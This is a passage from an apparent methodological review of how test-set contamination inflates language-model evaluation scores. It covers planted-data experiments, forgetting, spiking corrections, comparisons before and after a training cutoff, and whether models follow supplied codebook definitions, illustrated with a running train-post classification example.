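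This is good evidence that exposure inflates accuracy, but weak evidence of how much it usually does so. The training data contained each answer in two formats, with 32 copies of each, and the exposure came after pretraining. Singh also ran the adapters at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened them, so stronger settings might have produced larger gains. A model that labels train posts is already well above chance before exposure, so there are fewer mistakes for exposure to correct.

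In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation test sets to pretraining data. They first removed any test sentences already in the data, then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They then resumed training from saved checkpoints of each model, with 1, 10 or 100 copies of each test item mixed in. They measured performance with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

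Adding test sentences together with their translations to the training data raised BLEU by up to 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger. To check whether the models had become better translators in general, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on the following year's sentences, which they hadn't added. The average gains were up to 26 points larger on the added sentences than on the following year's.

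Adding only the original sentences or only the translations to the training data had small and inconsistent effects, and extra copies made little difference. This is consistent with the classification experiments on unlabelled texts. However, adding both the sentences and the translations separately, without marking which belonged together, inflated scores more than adding the translations alone. By analogy, publishing a dataset's posts and labels in separate files may not fully protect it from contamination.

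Kocyigit and colleagues also planted test sentences in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, languages they had deliberately left out of the training data. Even 100 copies did not measurably inflate the scores. A model apparently needs some grasp of the material before seeing the answers can raise its score.

Long answers are harder to recall than labels. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with written solutions. Accuracy stayed near its uncontaminated level with up to 10 copies, then jumped to the maximum at around 100.

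The gains came from verbatim recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, also removed much of the gain, especially for long solutions. One wrong word can spoil the rest of a memorised solution, but a classifier has to recall only a word or two, so labels probably need far fewer repetitions in the training data.

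Even a single copy of MATH made the models much better at predicting the text of its solutions, but it didn't change their accuracy. In the terms of *Data Contamination*, the models had begun to memorise the solutions without exploiting them.

### Dilution and forgetting

Bordt and colleagues make the main case that small leaks often don't matter. They trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on text that contained questions from seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and held out 10,000 similar questions. Each included question appeared 4 to 144 times.

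The first experiments used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model that popularised it as the best use of a fixed computing budget. At that ratio, four copies raised accuracy from 42% to 48% for the smallest model and from 52% to 68% for the largest. With 144 copies, every model scored above 95%.

The effect of contamination shrank as Bordt and colleagues added other training text. For the smallest model, 12 copies of the test questions raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio of training text to model size, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the ratio. Developers of recent models often go well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B at more than ten times the ratio.

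In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of training. After the model had trained on a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text, even questions planted 144 times gave no advantage. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.

They also tested OLMo 7B, an open model, by adding four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that rise had disappeared. Accuracy on two benchmarks had returned to its uncontaminated level, while accuracy on the other two was still about 2 points above it.

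Weight decay, a standard part of training, helps to explain the forgetting. At each step, the training algorithm shrinks all the model's weights by a tiny fraction before adding what it has learned from the latest text. The share of an update made at step *t₁* that directly survives at step *t₂* is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

where *γᵢ* is the learning rate at step *i*, which controls the size of updates, and *λ* is the weight-decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a setting of 0.1, each step preserves 99.997% of earlier updates, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left.

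Bordt and colleagues found that their small models forgot even faster than this formula implies, so they used it to estimate that OLMo 7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Nobody has confirmed this by experiment at Llama's scale, and the estimate does not show that the model forgot any of the other 90%.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns in *Hubble*. They trained matched pairs of models, one with planted test items and one without, at sizes of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. A single copy of a test item raised accuracy on three benchmarks in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect grew more slowly with the number of copies when the models were trained on 500 billion.

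The timing of exposure during training also mattered. When Wei et al. planted items only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model didn't retain them. It retained items planted in the last quarter more strongly than items spread throughout. Kocyigit et al. and Bordt et al. instead found that spreading items evenly did the most damage, but all three groups found that early exposure did the least.

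### Why the experiments point different ways

The experiments differ in what they change and what they hold fixed:

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Copies of each item | Task | Gain from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 7 and 31 billion | 32 in each of two formats, after pretraining | Choosing one of four values | 3 to 11 points |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | 1, 10 or 100 | Translation | Up to 9 and 30 BLEU points |
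| Godey and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to hundreds of passes, in the last stage | Mostly multiple-choice questions | 8 points on average, not all of it inflation |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | 1 to 3,162 | Written solutions in mathematics | Almost none up to 10 copies, near the maximum from about 100 |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million to 1.6 billion | 4 to 144 | Mostly multiple-choice questions | 6 to 54 points, falling to none with enough new text |
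| Wei and colleagues (Hubble) | 1 and 8 billion | 1 to 256 | Mostly multiple-choice questions | Visible from one copy on three benchmarks, weaker with more text |

The large effects come from many copies, late exposure or a training set that is small for the model. Bordt and colleagues and the Hubble team both reduced the effect by adding clean text while keeping the number of copies fixed. These findings are compatible, but it is uncertain which conditions resemble the training of a commercial model. A larger web crawl may pick up proportionally more copies of a popular dataset, in which case the extra text wouldn't dilute it. Larger models also tend to gain more from the same exposure, and the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in the table.

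Where the train team's file ends up matters a great deal. One copy on an obscure web page, among trillions of tokens of pretraining text, would probably have no measurable effect. If a developer added the labelled posts to its instruction-tuning data, the model would be trained on them near the end of training, so later training would do little to erase their effect.

None of the six experiments had a model label texts using a codebook. The direct evidence on classification is older or narrower. *Data Contamination* found exploitation but tested only BERT. The film-review models of Jiang and colleagues were too weak to be informative, and the gains from labelled tweets in *CoreEval* came from exposure after pretraining, which tends to have a larger effect.

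Studies also disagree about reworded items. Wei and colleagues found that paraphrases of test questions in the training data didn't help a model with the originals, which agrees with the results on MATH. Singh found that the gains persisted when the tasks were paraphrased and when their names and structure were changed. But the reworded tasks kept the same answer key, so the model could still reproduce the answers it had learned. In the soft-contamination experiments, training on reworded puzzles after pretraining did raise scores. Rewording an old dataset is therefore an unreliable way to remove inflation.

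### Correcting a score by spiking

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a five-step method that helps a developer prepare for contamination. The developer inserts some test items into the training data at known rates and uses them to learn what memorisation looks like in that particular model. The team includes several of the Hubble researchers and tested the method on the Hubble models.

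1. Before training, the developer chooses some test items at random, inserts them a known number of times and keeps others out.
2. After training, the developer calculates a memorisation signal for each of these items. A common one is based on how probable the model finds the least likely words in the item, since a model that has seen a text is less surprised by its odd words.
3. The developer fits a curve with two parameters that converts the signal into a probability. For any other test item *i*, the curve then gives *mᵢ*, the probability that the item was in the training data.
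4. A second model helps to estimate *qᵢ*, the probability that the first model would have answered item *i* correctly without exposure.
5. The developer combines these with the observed result *yᵢ*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The corrected accuracy over *n* items is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i q_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\right]$$

If the model answers an item correctly, but there is a 90% chance it had already seen the item and it would have had only a 60% chance of being right without exposure, the item counts as 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 of a correct answer.

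One simpler method skips the second model and weights each item in proportion to 1 − *mᵢ*, so that probable leaks hardly count. Another ignores the observed answers and averages the *qᵢ*. The weighting method fails when the leaked items are unusually hard. In the earlier example, with a reported accuracy of 75% and a true accuracy of 66%, dropping the exposed posts would give 70% because the remaining posts are easier than the full set. The combined method would give 66% if its estimates were perfect.

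Wei and colleagues simulated tests of 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 30% of the questions contaminated. The table shows each method's typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points:

| Method | Random items, 1 copy | Random items, 16 copies | Random items, 64 or 256 copies | Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | Hard items, 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
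| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Estimated answers only | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined method works well when contamination is moderate or heavy and the leaked items are a random sample. It makes the accuracy estimate worse when only easy items have leaked, because the model would have got those right anyway. When hard items have leaked, it halves the error to about 15 points. With a single copy, the signal barely separates exposed from unexposed items, but accuracy is also only slightly inflated.

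The simulated conditions are somewhat more favorable than real ones. Wei and colleagues replaced the contaminated model's answers on uncontaminated items with the clean model's, which removes the random differences between two training runs. They planted only exact copies, and they tested question answering and sentence completion, not text classification.

The method takes little effort for a developer. About 10 spiked items were enough to calibrate the memorisation curve, although estimating the answers took several hundred. A curve calibrated on Wikipedia passages also worked on other benchmarks. On heavily contaminated MMLU questions, it gave the weighting method an error of 5.5 points, compared with 13.1 with no correction. A developer could therefore spike its data once and help outside researchers correct scores on datasets built later. The train team can't do this alone because it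 would need the list of spiked items and the model's word probabilities.

A corrected average can also hide errors on individual questions. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, studied methods that suppress memorised answers while a model is generating text. Researchers usually judge these methods by whether the contaminated model's average returns to that of a clean model. Hou and colleagues point out that if a method leaves scores on half the questions 10 points too high and pushes the other half 10 points too low, the averages match even though the score on every question is wrong.

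Errors can also cancel across categories. If a correction left accuracy 10 points too high on the 250 complaints and 5 points too low on the 500 reports, each error would amount to 25 posts. The team's overall accuracy would then be correct, even though the difference it found between complaints and reports would be off by 15 points.

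## Comparing scores before and after a training cutoff

Planting answers in the training data requires control over the training. Someone who can only query a finished model can easily compare its scores on items published before and after its training cutoff instead. If the model may have been trained on the older items but not the newer ones, a lower score on the newer items could indicate that the score on the older ones is inflated.

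Suppose the train team also collects 1,000 posts from October 2025, and the same coders label them with the same codebook. The model, whose training data ends in June 2026, classifies 855 of these correctly, compared with 820 of the posts from October 2026. Exposure could explain the 3.5-point gap, but the comparison alone doesn't establish that it does.

### The argument from dates

Set out in full, the reasoning is:

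1. The model is more accurate on items from before its cutoff than on later ones.
2. It could have met the earlier items in training, but not the later ones.
3. Without exposure, it would have been equally accurate on both.
4. So exposure explains the gap.

Let *U* be the accuracy a model would have without exposure and *I* the inflation. Reported accuracy is *U* + *I*, so

$$\text{gap} = (U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}}) + (I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}})$$

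The gap between the scores on earlier and later items equals the inflation in the earlier score only if the two sets are equally hard for the model and the later score is not inflated.

Sampling error could account for most of the 3.5 points. With 1,000 posts in each batch, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 6.7 points. A change in what people post about could account for all of it:

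| Category | Accuracy in both years | Posts in October 2025 | Correct | Posts in October 2026 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 90% | 650 | 585 | 500 | 450 |
| Complaint | 80% | 150 | 120 | 250 | 200 |
| Request | 87% | 150 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Other | 40% | 50 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| All | | 1,000 | 855 | 1,000 | 820 |

Here the model is equally accurate on each category in both years. It scores higher on the older posts because more of them are reports, which it classifies more accurately than other posts.

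Comparing the years category by category would reveal this, but posts can also become harder within a category. If a new company took over the trains in August 2026, the October posts would name managers who were not in the model's training data, and the model might not detect that a post blames someone responsible. The model would then have an advantage on the older posts from its general knowledge of the subject, which need not be contamination.

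### What a cutoff date separates

A single date may not describe all of a model's training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025 but its post-training data runs to May 2026. Using the earlier date would mean treating eight months of possibly exposed material as unseen. Stated cutoffs also vary between models, from June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot stated no cutoff in the sources the review examined.

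A dataset's release date can also be misleading because the data in it may be older. *SoftGene* (2026), which uses language models to describe what groups of genes do, built its test from late-2025 releases of two public databases. Both releases came after GPT-4.1 nano's cutoff, but many of their annotations are older. The study concludes that using recent releases reduces the possibility of contamination but does not eliminate it.

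Errors like these usually shrink the gap between the two scores. If the training data included some of the supposedly new items, both scores are inflated, and the gap understates how much the score on the old items is inflated.

### Sixteen datasets and twelve early models

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used dates to look for contamination in text classification. They tested 12 models, released between May 2020 and March 2023, on 16 classification datasets from 2009 to 2023, which gave 192 model-dataset pairs. The dataset came out before the model's training cutoff in 136 pairs and after it in 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline.

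Models did so significantly more often on the earlier datasets, both zero-shot and with examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo, for instance, beat the baseline zero-shot on all 12 datasets from before its cutoff, but on only one of the four later ones:

| Later dataset | What the model has to judge | Majority baseline | GPT-3.5-turbo, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4Wills | The validity of statements in wills | 55.7% | 41.6% |
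| CREPE | Whether a question rests on a false assumption | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| FOMC | Whether a sentence points to tighter or looser monetary policy | 49.4% | 59.5% |
| NewsMet | Whether a headline is metaphorical | 52.3% | 51.1% |

Even the one success may have come from a leak. The creators of the FOMC dataset, named after the committee that sets US interest rates, had tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it. Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those tests to update its models.

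They then excluded five of the 56 later pairings because the model could write examples of the task on request, a possible sign of exposure. In the remaining 51, the only model to beat the baseline significantly was an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, on a dataset of sentiment in news articles. They concluded that models rarely beat the baseline without demonstrated task contamination.

To check that the newer datasets weren't simply harder, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models. They also looked at how well models did on each dataset after training on its labelled examples. A dataset's release year explained almost none of the variation in those scores (*R*² = 0.001).

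This shows that the newer tasks are about as easy to learn from examples as the older ones, but they may still be harder to do from instructions alone. Kanganis and Keith (2025) point out in *Op-Fed* that the FOMC dataset labels the sentence "In addition, U.S. inflation remains muted" as dovish (favouring looser policy), even though the speaker hasn't said anything about policy. A model can learn this convention from labelled examples, but a zero-shot model has to guess it.

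Most of the 51 pairings are also weak evidence about models that people would choose for classification. In 31, the model had no instruction tuning, and only two involve GPT-3.5-turbo. Models without instruction tuning often fail to produce a label. The original GPT-3 scored 0.3% zero-shot on SST-2, a two-category set of film-review sentences from 2013 on which random guessing would score about 50%. It scored 91.7% with examples in the prompt. A very low zero-shot score on a new dataset may therefore have nothing to do with its being new.

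Accuracy can also understate a model's usefulness when one category dominates. Suppose that 728 of 1,000 questions contain no false assumption, as in CREPE. A model that catches 80% of the false assumptions and correctly labels 68% of the other questions is clearly useful. But its accuracy is 71.3%, below the 72.8% baseline of always answering "no false assumption".

Excluding the five pairings probably biased the result further. In three of them, all involving the FOMC dataset, the models beat the baseline zero-shot. A capable model may be able to write examples of a task it has only read about, so this filter can remove good performance as well as contamination.

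Li and Flanigan considered whether the later GPT-3 models did better on old datasets because instruction tuning had improved them in general. They rejected this explanation because one upgrade raised accuracy on the older datasets and lowered it on the newer ones. Their detailed results support the claimed drop only for zero-shot prompts, where accuracy fell on five of the seven newer datasets. When the prompt included examples, accuracy rose on five of the seven.

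They describe the method as "high recall, but low precision", meaning that it will catch most cases where contamination raises scores but will also flag differences that have other causes. For the models of 2020 to 2023, their study is good evidence that scores on old datasets poorly predicted scores on new ones, but weaker evidence about why.

### Newer models against the majority baseline

Kanganis and Keith tested GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 zero-shot on labels that were not yet public when the models came out in August 2025. Three economics students labelled each of the 1,044 sentences, which came from transcripts of the interest-rate committee's meetings between 1977 and 2008.

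| Question about the sentence | Majority baseline | Range of the four models | Range of individual coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it express an opinion? | 52% | 72–80% | 85–95% |
| Does it concern monetary policy? | 56% | 73–76% | 85–89% |
| Does it take context to tell whether it concerns monetary policy? | 59% | 24–47% | 86–89% |
| Does it support tightening, oppose it or neither? | 59% | 29–61% | 79–89% |
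| Does it take context to tell the stance? | 85% | 15–29% | 85–93% |

The finding that models rarely beat the baseline on new data no longer holds in general. On the first two questions, every model beat the baseline by at least 17 points. On stance, only Claude Opus 4.1 beat it, and its two-point lead on 159 sentences is well within sampling error.

Scores on the last question, about context, are so far below the baseline that inability is unlikely to explain them. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 15%, the same as it would have by always giving the rarer answer. The models probably applied a different meaning of "needs context" than the coders did.

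The transcripts had been public for years, so the models could have seen them in training, though not paired with the new labels. Later models may do better than these four.

### Ways to hold difficulty constant

A method that can't have memorised the old datasets can show whether the new ones are harder. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) compared language models on 24 established classification datasets and eight released after October 2024, most of them tables rather than texts. They scored each model by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

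GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.731 on the established datasets to 0.664 on the new ones. The score of TabPFN-3 Plus, a classifier for tables that isn't a language model, also fell, from 0.736 to 0.693. Elsewhere the paper gives a larger drop for TabPFN, from 0.772 to 0.695, so it is unclear which model's score fell more. Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are probably just harder.

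Their result for GLM-4.7-Flash also supports this. They couldn't find enough datasets newer than the model's training data, so it may have been trained on some of the "new" datasets. Its score still fell, from 0.667 on the old datasets to 0.607 on the "new" ones.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff. On the later tasks, its success rate fell by 19 percentage points in Java, to 32.8%, and by 14 in Scala, to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, the success rate was low throughout and hardly changed. If the later tasks were simply harder, we would expect a decline in all four languages, although the OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall.

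If exposure causes the gap, models should also score higher on items that appear more often online, but only on items published before the cutoff. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem and used a regression to control for its difficulty rating.

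For problems that predate GPT-4's September 2021 training cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case (95% interval 3.9% to 5.1%). For later problems, the increase was 0.0% (−1.4% to 1.4%). A general rise in difficulty wouldn't produce this pattern. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor might affect both exposure and performance.

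Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy on original and altered versions of the same dataset. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five well-known tables that the models had memorised and five newer ones, with 20 labelled examples in each prompt. They made changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as altering irrelevant digits, renaming columns and rounding numbers. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised tables and didn't change appreciably on the newer ones. In predicting which Titanic passengers survived, altering digits and disguising names was enough to cut GPT-4's accuracy from 96% to 82%.

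This is stronger evidence than a gap in scores between old and new datasets. Such a gap could arise because the old tables are easier, but that wouldn't explain why small changes lower scores only on the old tables. The method is harder to apply to text, because changing a few words of a post may change its correct label.

Removing old items can also change which model looks best. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions, and again on 94 that it considered clean. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53, and Claude Opus dropped from second to ninth. The study attributes the change to contamination. However, 46 of the 94 questions were additions to the original set, and 94 is too few to reliably separate models of similar ability, so some of the change in ranking is probably noise.

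### When the decline disappears

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the way questions are written can remove the gap between scores before and after a cutoff. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from the papers into 1,643 questions that take several steps to answer. They tested eight models with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

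On average, the models did 2.19 points *better* on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). The interval treats the 16 results, one per model and subject, as independent. But all eight models answered the same questions, so if the later ones were easier, all eight would improve together. Zhang and colleagues say the later questions may be easier because more papers may contain trivial results as the number of papers grows.

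They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five key terms from each abstract. On 400 of the same papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff than for those published before it. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff. The smaller declines are within sampling error, since 2,000 blanks split evenly between the two periods would give a margin of about 4 points. The larger declines are better evidence that the type of question matters.

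Rewording existing questions had a similar effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had declined after their cutoffs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but they showed no clear decline once o4-mini had rewritten the problems. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewriting turned GPT-4's 1-point decline into a 3-point gain, but only reduced GPT-4o-mini's decline from 7.6 points to 5.0. The remaining decline makes sense because rewording a question doesn't supply facts about an event that are missing from a model's training data.

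To investigate the cause, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and wrote one question of each type for each paper. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the model's probability of giving an answer would change if a particular training document counted slightly more. Among 10,000 training documents, the source paper was the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones.

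Part of this difference is unsurprising because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract word for word. The difference fits the idea that having read a paper helps a model more with restoring its wording than with solving a new problem based on it, but the calculation doesn't show whether either type of question became easier for the model.

These tests all involve answering questions, so they apply to classification by analogy. A product review that uses its star rating as the gold label resembles the fill-in-the-blank case because the rating appeared next to the text. A train post labeled with a new codebook is closer to the rewritten questions because its label was never part of the source.

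Zhang and colleagues stress that the absence of a decline doesn't rule out contamination. The way results are plotted can also hide a decline. *InteractBench* (2026) looked for a sudden drop in the programming scores of six model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found only gradual changes. But for each year, it plotted the average score on all problems from that year onwards, which smooths out sudden changes. If a model solved 80% of the problems from each year up to 2023 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems each year, the plotted score would fall only from 53% for 2023 to 40% for 2024.

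### What a gap tells the builder of a classification set

The train team can largely rule out memorization as the cause of its 3.5-point gap. Nobody had labelled the older posts with the team's codebook before the model's cutoff, so the training data can't have included the posts with those labels. The posts alone may have been included, but in most of the experiments, exposure to unlabelled texts hardly affected accuracy. A change in the posts is a more likely cause. Memorization would be a serious possibility if the gold labels had been star ratings or the later outcome of a rumour, because the training data could have included those.

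An older model can help measure the change in difficulty. GPT-4.1's stated cutoff is June 2024, so both batches of posts are new to it. If it scores 74% on the 2025 posts and 71% on the 2026 posts, the 3-point gap can't come from having trained on the earlier batch. That leaves only half a point of the newer model's gap to explain. The comparison assumes that harder posts lower both models' accuracy equally. Its margin of error could be as large as 5 points, so it can reveal a large effect of exposure but not a small one.

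The team could also check whether the newer model does especially well on older posts that many websites quoted, after accounting for how clear the posts are. If it had this advantage only on posts written before the cutoff, the advantage would be harder to explain by a change in subject matter.

Finding no gap is reassuring only if the test could have detected one. With 200 posts from each year, the margin of error is about 7.5 points, so scores could be equal even with substantial inflation. A difference in difficulty can also hide the effect of exposure. If exposure raised the score on the older posts by 4 points, but those posts were hard enough to lower it by 4, the two scores would match.

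Task contamination may leave no gap between the two years' scores, however many posts the team labels. A model trained on labelled complaints from bus passengers would have an advantage on the train posts from both years.

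## Whether the model applies the supplied definitions or familiar label meanings

In step 3 of its reasoning, the train team assumes that the model reads each post and applies the four supplied definitions. This assumption can fail even if nobody has labelled the posts before, because the model learned a meaning of "complaint" in training and may apply that instead of the team's definition.

### Three kinds of prior knowledge

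When a model applies a label scheme, it may draw on the everyday meaning of the label names, knowledge of a published codebook, and memory of the labels in a particular dataset.

A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "complaint" mislabels the post about the freezing platform, which the codebook classifies as a *report*, but it still labels most of the real complaints correctly.

A model that has read ACLED's published codebook may apply its minimum of three participants even if the prompt omits that rule. This helps it classify any text coded by ACLED's rules, whereas remembering a dataset's labels helps only with the texts in that dataset. Applying ACLED's minimum makes the model less accurate on texts coded by the Crowd Counting Consortium's rules.

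Halterman and Keith distinguish three kinds of definition that a researcher can supply: the bare label name, a dictionary definition, and a stipulative definition, which gives a word a new meaning for one project. If the prompt contains only the name, the model has to use the everyday meaning. If the prompt contains a stipulative definition, the model may still apply the everyday meaning instead.

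As with other exposure, whether this counts as contamination depends on the claim:

| What the model brings | Claim: it labels texts like these correctly | Claim: it applies whatever codebook it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday meaning of the names | Not contamination, since it helps equally with later texts | Contamination where the name alone gives the right label |
| Knowledge of a published codebook | Not contamination while the project keeps that codebook | Contamination, since the rule didn't come from the prompt |
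| Memory of the dataset's labels | Contamination | Contamination |

For most practical projects, it would be wrong to call a model's knowledge of English contamination. Whether the model applies the supplied definitions rather than the labels' familiar meanings matters when a team plans to revise its definitions, or when it reports its score as evidence that the model can follow new ones.

### How a model can score 90% without the codebook

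*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reproduces the codebook of BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. The codebook defines terrorism as premeditated political violence by non-state groups against noncombatants. An attack whose main target is a police checkpoint doesn't count, even if it harms civilians. A suicide bombing at an army training area is classified as a guerrilla attack, though many newspaper readers would call both attacks terrorism.

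Suppose a team has 1,000 news reports and a codebook that excludes attacks on soldiers from terrorism. The codebook and the everyday meaning of terrorism give the same label for 900 reports and differ on the other 100, which describe attacks on soldiers. Model A applies the everyday meaning to every report without error, so it scores 90% against the codebook. Model B applies the codebook but mislabels 10% of reports on every subject, so it also scores 90%. On the 100 attacks on soldiers, Model A scores 0% and Model B scores 90%.

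Let *d* be the share of items on which the two meanings disagree, *a* the model's accuracy on those items and *c* its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-d)\,c + d\,a$$

With *d* = 0.1, the difference between never following the written definition and always following it is worth only 10 points of accuracy.

If 450 of the reports are terrorism under the codebook, Model A labels 550 as terrorism, because all 100 of its errors are false positives. Model B misses 45 and wrongly adds 55, so it labels 460. A study of how terrorism changes over time would be much safer with Model B.

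Researchers seldom know in advance which items separate the two meanings. They can instead alter the codebook and see how the model's answers change.

### Attaching definitions to the wrong names

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made the label name and the definition conflict on every item.

1. They take a codebook and a set of texts that humans have labelled with it.
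2. They leave each definition as it is, with its clarifications and examples, but attach it to a different label name. No definition keeps its own name.
3. They give the model the altered codebook and one text, without labelled examples, and ask for a label.
4. They count the answer as following the definition if it is the name now attached to the correct definition. They count it as following the original mapping if it is the label that the human coders gave. Any other valid label counts as neither.
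5. They repeat this with ten different rearrangements on the same 1,000 texts from each dataset.

Suppose the codebook is altered so that the definition of terrorism is labeled "riot", and the model classifies a report of a foiled attempt to blow up a gas pipeline. "Riot" is correct under the supplied definitions, "terrorism" is correct under the original mapping, and "assassination" is wrong under both. With the unaltered codebook, "terrorism" is correct either way, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model applied the supplied definition or the label's familiar meaning.

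The main results are for Mistral-7B. The last column gives the share of answers that would match the reassigned definition if the model picked labels at random:

| Texts | Definition | Original mapping | Neither | Unusable answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Political violence (12 labels) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
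| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that models rarely treat reassigned definitions as authoritative. That seems right for Mistral-7B, which followed them about as often as a random guesser would.

The definitions evidently affected the model's answers, even though they didn't determine them. With the label names alone, Mistral-7B reached a weighted F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size) of 0.44 on political violence. With scrambled definitions, it gave the original label only 21% of the time. The two measures aren't identical, but the drop is large.

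Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on thousands of labelled examples from each dataset and repeated the audit. Agreement with the original mapping rose by 5 to 29 points across all six combinations of model and dataset. The share of answers that followed the definition fell by 3 to 4 points on protest events for both models, and rose reliably only for Llama on manifestos, by 2 points. Accuracy with the unaltered codebook improved in every case.

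This isn't surprising, since every training example rewarded the original pairing of name and definition. It suggests that task contamination has a drawback. A model trained on examples labelled under someone else's definition of protest may score better on a standard protest dataset but be harder to adapt to a new definition.

### Richer codebooks and reversed entries

A detailed codebook can still help a great deal. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) studied political event coding, in which the model labels what one actor did to another. The label names are a poor guide to the codebook's rules, under which an activist who announces a hunger strike is threatening, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it is yielding.

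He and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 examples in 15 categories. The average macro-F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with worked examples and rules for difficult cases as well. The models must therefore have used information from the codebook that the label names didn't supply.

On a subset of 312 items, He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the rich codebook without changing their wording. On average, 21.2% of the answers changed, or about 66 per model. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the effect. The result shows that the models applied the rules inconsistently, but it doesn't show that they relied on the label names instead, since those hadn't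 changed either.

He and colleagues also changed the label names. With neutral names such as LABEL_1, the models still reached a weighted F1 of 0.519 with the rich codebook, but the score fell to 0.081 when the researchers swapped the names between definitions.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears because the renaming left some of the original names in the prompt, as He et al. acknowledge. The instructions still told the model to label a protest that makes a request as PROTEST, although that name now belonged to another definition. Some definitions also referred to other categories by their old names, as did the sample answers in the swapped version. A model that followed the instructions would therefore have scored lower, and the test can't separate the effect of familiar label meanings from that of contradictory instructions.

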